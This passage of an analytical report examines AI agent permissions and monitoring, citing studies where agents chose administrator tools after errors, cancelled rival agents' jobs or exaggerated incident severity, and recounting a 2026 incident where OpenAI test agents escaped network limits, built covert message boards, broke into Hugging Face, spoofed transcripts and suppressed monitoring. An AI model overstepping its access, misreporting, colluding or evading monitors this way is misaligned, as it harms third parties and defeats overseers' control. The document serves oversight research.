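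The second premise is therefore too strong. A company can rule out a lot of access before the run, but it has to decide on the rest during it. Whoever decides whether a request for more access fits the task faces the same question as a guard and can make the same mistakes.

### When agents choose more power than they need

A company that cannot predict what a task needs might give an agent both weak and powerful tools and rely on it to choose sensibly. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 simulated scenarios. Each offered three tools with limited privileges and three with more, and any of the six could complete the task. The limited tools returned a temporary error on their first use and worked on the second. The agent had up to five turns, and the researchers counted a failure if it used a powerful tool before trying all three limited ones.

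Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors had a large effect. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one limited tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

In one example, a user asked an agent based on Qwen3-4B to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent correctly chose the tool that advisers use, which returned error 503 (service unavailable) and a message to retry. Instead of retrying or trying the other two ordinary enrolment tools, the agent used an administrator's tool to force the enrolment through without the usual checks.

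The temporary errors were part of the design, so these rates do not measure how often agents do this in normal work. But the enrolment case is a good argument for prevention, because the user would have lost nothing if the administrator's tool had been removed.

Training is a less reliable remedy. Teaching two models to refuse harmful requests lowered one model's rate of choosing excessive power from 68.8% to 62.5% but raised the other's from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training specifically against choosing excessive power worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) also used training to reduce the use of excessive access, by 7 percentage points, and concluded that such training does not replace permission checks.

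### Competing agents on shared systems

*Permitted but Unauthorized*, published in November 2026, examines agents whose permissions are much broader than their assignments. In each run, two agents based on the same model share a system. A written record assigns each agent its own work, but each agent's account can also act on the other's work. A program reads the logs and counts a crossing whenever an agent changes something that belongs to the other.

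In the first environment, each agent prepares a software release, and both need the same limited pool of computers. An agent can hold the other back by cancelling its jobs. The experiment varied whether agents earned their reward for their own result or for beating the other, whether the harness listed the hostile action among the available moves, and whether it stated what the action would achieve. These are the numbers of runs with a crossing, out of 52 in each condition:

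| Reward | Hostile action listed? | Effect stated? | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | No | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Beating the other | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Beating the other | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents had the tool for cancelling jobs in every condition, so permissions cannot explain the differences between conditions. A company could avoid much of the problem by not presenting hostile actions as options and not rewarding agents for beating each other. Still, the environment put the agents under unusual pressure. The agent that started behind did not finish its own release in any of 1,247 runs, so it may not have had a realistic honest alternative.

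The newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not cross in any of 100 runs, although Opus 5.5 may have suspected a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each crossed in 9 of 10 runs in the second environment, under the condition most likely to provoke crossings. When the newer models explained their restraint, they mentioned harm or fairness about 88% of the time and their assignment only about 28%, so they might be less careful about a crossing that seemed harmless.

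In the second environment, two agents each have to resolve a security incident before a deadline. Both need the same escalation slot, but there is enough time for both to finish. The study compared runs without protection to runs with one of two runtime authorisation layers: a fixed rule that refused any action on work assigned to the other agent, or a language model that judged each call using the assignment record.

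| Protection, 40 runs per model | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 crossings, no missed deadlines | 27 crossings, 15 missed deadlines | 24 crossings, 14 missed deadlines |
| Fixed rule | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Language model | Neither | No crossings, 1 missed deadline | Neither |

The missed deadlines are those of the agent that the other agent held back. The fixed rule refused exactly the actions that the study counted as crossings, so it was bound to stop all of them. The fall in missed deadlines is therefore better evidence that enforcing assignments protects one agent's work from the other.

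The paper argues that companies cannot set permissions for each task, because assignments change too often. But the fixed rule has much the same effect as permissions that change with every assignment. The rule needs an accurate record of who is responsible for what, which the experiment supplied and many companies may not have.

### Harm within an agent's authority

The one deadline missed under protection came from a false severity report. The system gives the escalation slot to the most severe incident, and each agent can set the severity of its own incident, so an agent can take the slot by exaggerating, without touching the other agent's work. Both protections allowed this because they checked only whose incident a call concerned. Agents misreported severity this way five times in the 240 protected runs. The effect was small because the other agent usually had time to finish anyway,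 but it could be larger where slots are scarcer.

One could object that the principal entrusted the agent only with reporting severity honestly, so exaggerating is overreach after all. That seems right under a broad reading of authority, but a control can apply that reading only if it has independent evidence of the incident's severity. Taking away the agent's permission to set severity would stop the exaggeration, but it would also stop honest updates when an incident gets worse.

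The third premise fails for the same reason in ordinary office work. Suppose some customers included their account numbers in their complaints, and nobody removed the numbers before the assistant read the complaints. The assistant needs access to the complaints and the mail tool to do its job, and that access is enough for it to leak the numbers.

### Which failures each approach handles

| Failure | Narrower permissions | Monitoring |
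|---|---|---|
| The assistant opens refund records to summarise complaints | Prevent it, if the task has no access to refund files | Can detect it, though perhaps after the assistant has read them |
| A scheduling assistant's offers depend on private reasons | Prevent it, if the assistant receives only free and busy times | Cannot detect it from one run without false alarms, as Pandey and colleagues proved |
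| An agent uses a credential it found | Prevent it only if someone has removed or restricted the credential | Can detect it, but only a guard can stop it |
| The assistant mails account numbers from the complaints it had to read | Cannot prevent it without withholding something the task needs | Can detect it by reading the outgoing mail |
| An agent exaggerates the severity of its own incident | Cannot prevent it without also blocking honest updates | Can detect it only with independent evidence |

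In the last case, neither approach works if the agent's own report is the only evidence of severity.

Narrowing permissions first is sensible because it stops some harm that a monitor would detect too late or not at all, but it also makes the remaining alerts less reliable. The earlier example had a million actions a month, with 100 cases of overreach and 4,000 false alarms. If narrower permissions prevent 80 of the 100 cases, the monitor will detect about 19 of the remaining 20, and the share of alerts that are real will fall from 2.3% to about 0.5%. To avoid this, the company would have to stop checking actions that the new limits have made harmless, and treat each refused call as a reason to look more closely at the rest of that agent's run.

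## The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had restricted the agents' access and set up security monitoring, but the agents got around the restrictions, and staff did not act on the early warnings in time. The problems began two months earlier, with tasks unrelated to hacking.

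### A spreadsheet and a missing file

In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on the events. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that linked to files on Google Drive, which it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. After reasoning at length, the agent tried to reach the files through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI ran so that agents could install software packages. The attempt failed but left a file on the service.

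On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy, and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this and started adding their own, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could now exchange messages. By 26 May, some were using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by drawing on information in the notes.

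The first agent overreached on 8 May when it tried to get round the block on internet access, even though it failed and did no harm. It is less clear whether the note was overreach. The agents' credential allowed them to write to Artifactory, and a sensible employee might well ask colleagues for a missing file. But OpenAI had given the agents that credential for installing packages, not for contacting one another. A step monitor would have had little basis for flagging the upload without the text of the note, from which it could have detected that the agent was addressing other agents.

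### What staff knew at each warning

OpenAI's staff noticed something wrong four times before they connected any of it with Hugging Face. Three of the warnings involved ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. The 27 June alert was for a port sweep, in which a program checks a network for services that respond.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they established or did | What they had not connected |
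|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | An internal team observed both | The security leaders who handled the July outage did not know what this team had seen meant |
| 27 June | A port sweep | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network, and advised that the run need not stop | Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before |
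| 5 July | An alert after Artifactory had failed under heavy use by agents | Responders found an administrator-level compromise, took the service offline and rebuilt it, and evaluations resumed on 7 July | The message board and the agents' internet access |
| 19 July | Unusual identity-related activity involving Artifactory | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs | The break-in at Hugging Face |

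The alert on 27 June was correct, and the responders traced it to the right source. They may have let the run continue because ExploitGym tasks involve hacking, so a port sweep could look like part of the task. But each agent's task was only to attack one target program using one specified flaw. Probing OpenAI's own network was outside its authority, and the agents' instructions would have made that clear.

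On 5 July, responders closed the route the agents had used to become administrators and removed the shared credential from new work. The rebuild cleared the message board, but the responders did not know its importance and left the agents other ways to communicate. The people at OpenAI who handled the June alert had identified the board, but that information had not reached the leaders who approved the July response. Just after midnight on 8 July (UTC), agents were on the internet again, and later that day they started a new board by writing messages into folder names.

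### The break-in and the missing page

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents acted as coordinators and assigned tasks to others.

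On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. At 04:38 on 11 July, agents first obtained confidential information from a Hugging Face server. Twenty-six minutes later, credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems were on the board. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many agents stopped at the same moment for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. By then, agents had run their own commands on 41 servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

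OpenAI learned of its agents' part in the break-in about a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). It already had monitors that read agents' reasoning, including those for its internal coding agents, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that they did not run on these evaluations.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted the company's security signals, and the combination of several signals revealed the attack. But Anzenna's *The agent was cheating on a test*, a blog post by a security vendor, relays that the detection system connected the signals correctly and never paged anyone. The attack ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

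OpenAI's response on 19 July was also slow compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03. At 14:43, agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. These agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Their actions had not contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face but led OpenAI to discover it.

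### How the two companies connected their investigations

Many of OpenAI's research runs had shared one Artifactory credential. A log that recorded only the account could not show whether an agent was leaving a note or installing a package. Removing the shared credential in July did not solve this, because agents could write to the new board without a credential.

Outside OpenAI, the agents made their origin even harder to trace, whether or not they intended to. They used the accounts of real Hugging Face users and sent some of their traffic through a computer that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud provider. Tracing the activity through accounts or network addresses would therefore have led first to people who had nothing to do with it. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but did not know which model the system used. The next day, OpenAI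 contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

OpenAI's responders found the connection on 20 July, when they discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had kept in an account on an outside storage service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

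The companies had no common trace identifier, so they had to rely on data that appeared in both sets of records. The credentials alone would have been weaker evidence than they seem, because the agents had found some of them on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. But the credentials, the server name and the storage account together made a coincidence unlikely.

Working out which agent did what took longer. METR matched messages on the board to the agent actions that posted them. From a sample of 100 messages, it estimated that its roughly 1,300 transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacking agents' actions from logs they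 had left on a rented machine.

Some of the transcripts were partly false because agents had developed a way to make them show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler ones. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed to manipulate records of tool calls affected the logs its monitors receive. Both accounts can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts METR read, or if OpenAI was describing other attempts. Setting up the deception left visible traces, so a monitor that read the earlier steps had a chance to detect it.

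### Tasks that no model had solved

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Per task, the unsolved ones came up about 47 times as often as the others. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

According to METR, the main board began after an agent concluded that its task was impossible, because the flaw it was supposed to use could not reveal the answer. The agent noticed that other agents were using the same service and posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages.

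An unsolved task may still be solvable. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. That is more than the 22% that no model had solved, possibly because an agent can sometimes get the answer another way. Impossible tasks cannot fully explain why agents joined the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so several thousand probably had one of the unsolved tasks, yet only about 1,200 joined. Some agents read the board, recognised the activity as hacking and declined to take part.

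Still, the agents turned to more serious overreach after hours without progress, much as agents in the earlier tests with failing tools turned to more powerful tools after repeated errors. A company could therefore examine long, unsuccessful runs more closely, even before an agent does anything forbidden.

Reading the agents' reasoning also changed the explanation for the attack. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were trying to get solutions to the test. METR found that they had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of starting the board. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would read their transcripts and reject answers they had not earned. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing by the attack. An investigator with only the server logs could easily have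 concluded that they wanted the answers.

### Would the new monitor have prevented it?

OpenAI tested its safeguards on records of the incident and claims they would have detected it. It reports that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

The other companies' evidence makes it plausible that a monitor could have raised such an alert. The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, and METR quotes them openly discussing their cheating. A monitor would have had plenty of material to examine before the first data left Hugging Face's servers. The main message board had opened more than two days earlier, on the evening of 8 July, and the actions that Hugging Face recovered begin about 50 hours before the data left.

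It is less clear that paging an engineer would have stopped the attack. On 27 June, people investigated an alert, traced it to the right evaluation and let the evaluation continue. A test on old records can show that a monitor would have raised an alert, but not how an engineer would have responded.

The test may also be partly circular. OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitor's ability to recognise this kind of behaviour. If the present monitor includes those improvements, its success on this incident is weak evidence that it would catch a different kind of attack. Success on known attacks also doesn't show how often the monitor would raise an alert about ordinary runs. This matters particularly for ExploitGym, where the legitimate work is hacking a target. A monitor that paged someone about every tenth agent would have caught the attack early, but it would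 have raised too many false alarms to be useful.

OpenAI also claims, based on preliminary experiments, that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Auto-review is a safeguard in Codex that checks tool calls needing extra permissions and can block them or refer them to the user.

These experiments applied auto-review to actions that the agents had already taken. In live use, blocking an action would change what the agent did next. It might give up, or it might find a route that the reviewer does not recognise as dangerous. Referring actions to the user would also achieve little in an evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, where nobody is watching each one.

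A guard that catches most dangerous actions protects less well against a group of agents than against one. If it misses 10% of attempts at a dangerous action and 50 agents try it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.5%, assuming independent errors. In practice the errors would not be independent, because a guard that blocks an action once will probably block similar ones. But these agents posted their successes for others to copy, so one miss could have helped hundreds of them.

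METR's investigation does not settle whether OpenAI is right. The effectiveness of safeguards and of OpenAI's response was outside the agreed scope, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. However, METR thinks OpenAI's usual filters against cyber attacks would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI had switched those filters off to measure what the models could do without them.

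METR's findings also have limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and could read only a small part of the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. It left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that the model had lied. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that, except where noted, this removed nothing important to its conclusions.

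The retrospective tests are still useful because a monitor that failed on a known attack would be inadequate. To measure how well the monitor works in practice, OpenAI would have to freeze its settings before running it on new evaluations, then record the false alarms and how staff responded each time it paged them.

### OpenAI's new rules for monitoring and escalation

Before the incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents and the training of its most advanced models. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, then its next model, the requirement covers all tool use.

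In the new system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each word fragment. They pass possible problems to larger automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning, tool calls and whole sequence of actions. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

OpenAI has also changed its rules for responding. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces suspicious activity, and staff are paged at any hour about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw sufficient reason to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

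If staff had applied the rule to the 19 July alert, they would have paused the runs by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. The rule would have helped less if the first alert had come during the 11 July break-in, when internal credentials reached the message board 26 minutes after the first data leak. The system therefore has to detect preparations for a break-in, such as unauthorised messages between agents.

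OpenAI is adding such signs and attempts to bypass security boundaries to its criteria for escalation. Staff had observed both in late May. The new plan is also meant to specify which teams must respond and who may stop a run or approve its restart. Other changes include more sensors on individual machines, decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them, and tools for stopping every run of a given type at once.

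### Later findings and California's lawsuit

A monitor works only if the agents cannot interfere with it. In early October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This further weakens the retrospective claims, because an agent replayed from an old record cannot switch the monitor off. In November, OpenAI published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

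California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards it has produced since July.

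The suit may reveal more about what OpenAI detected and when. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state alleges that company officials told the attorney general's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that OpenAI then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The most relevant evidence on that point is the observations of late May and the alert of 27 June. OpenAI's assessment of them varies slightly. On 26 August, it wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the accompanying blog post that they "should have".
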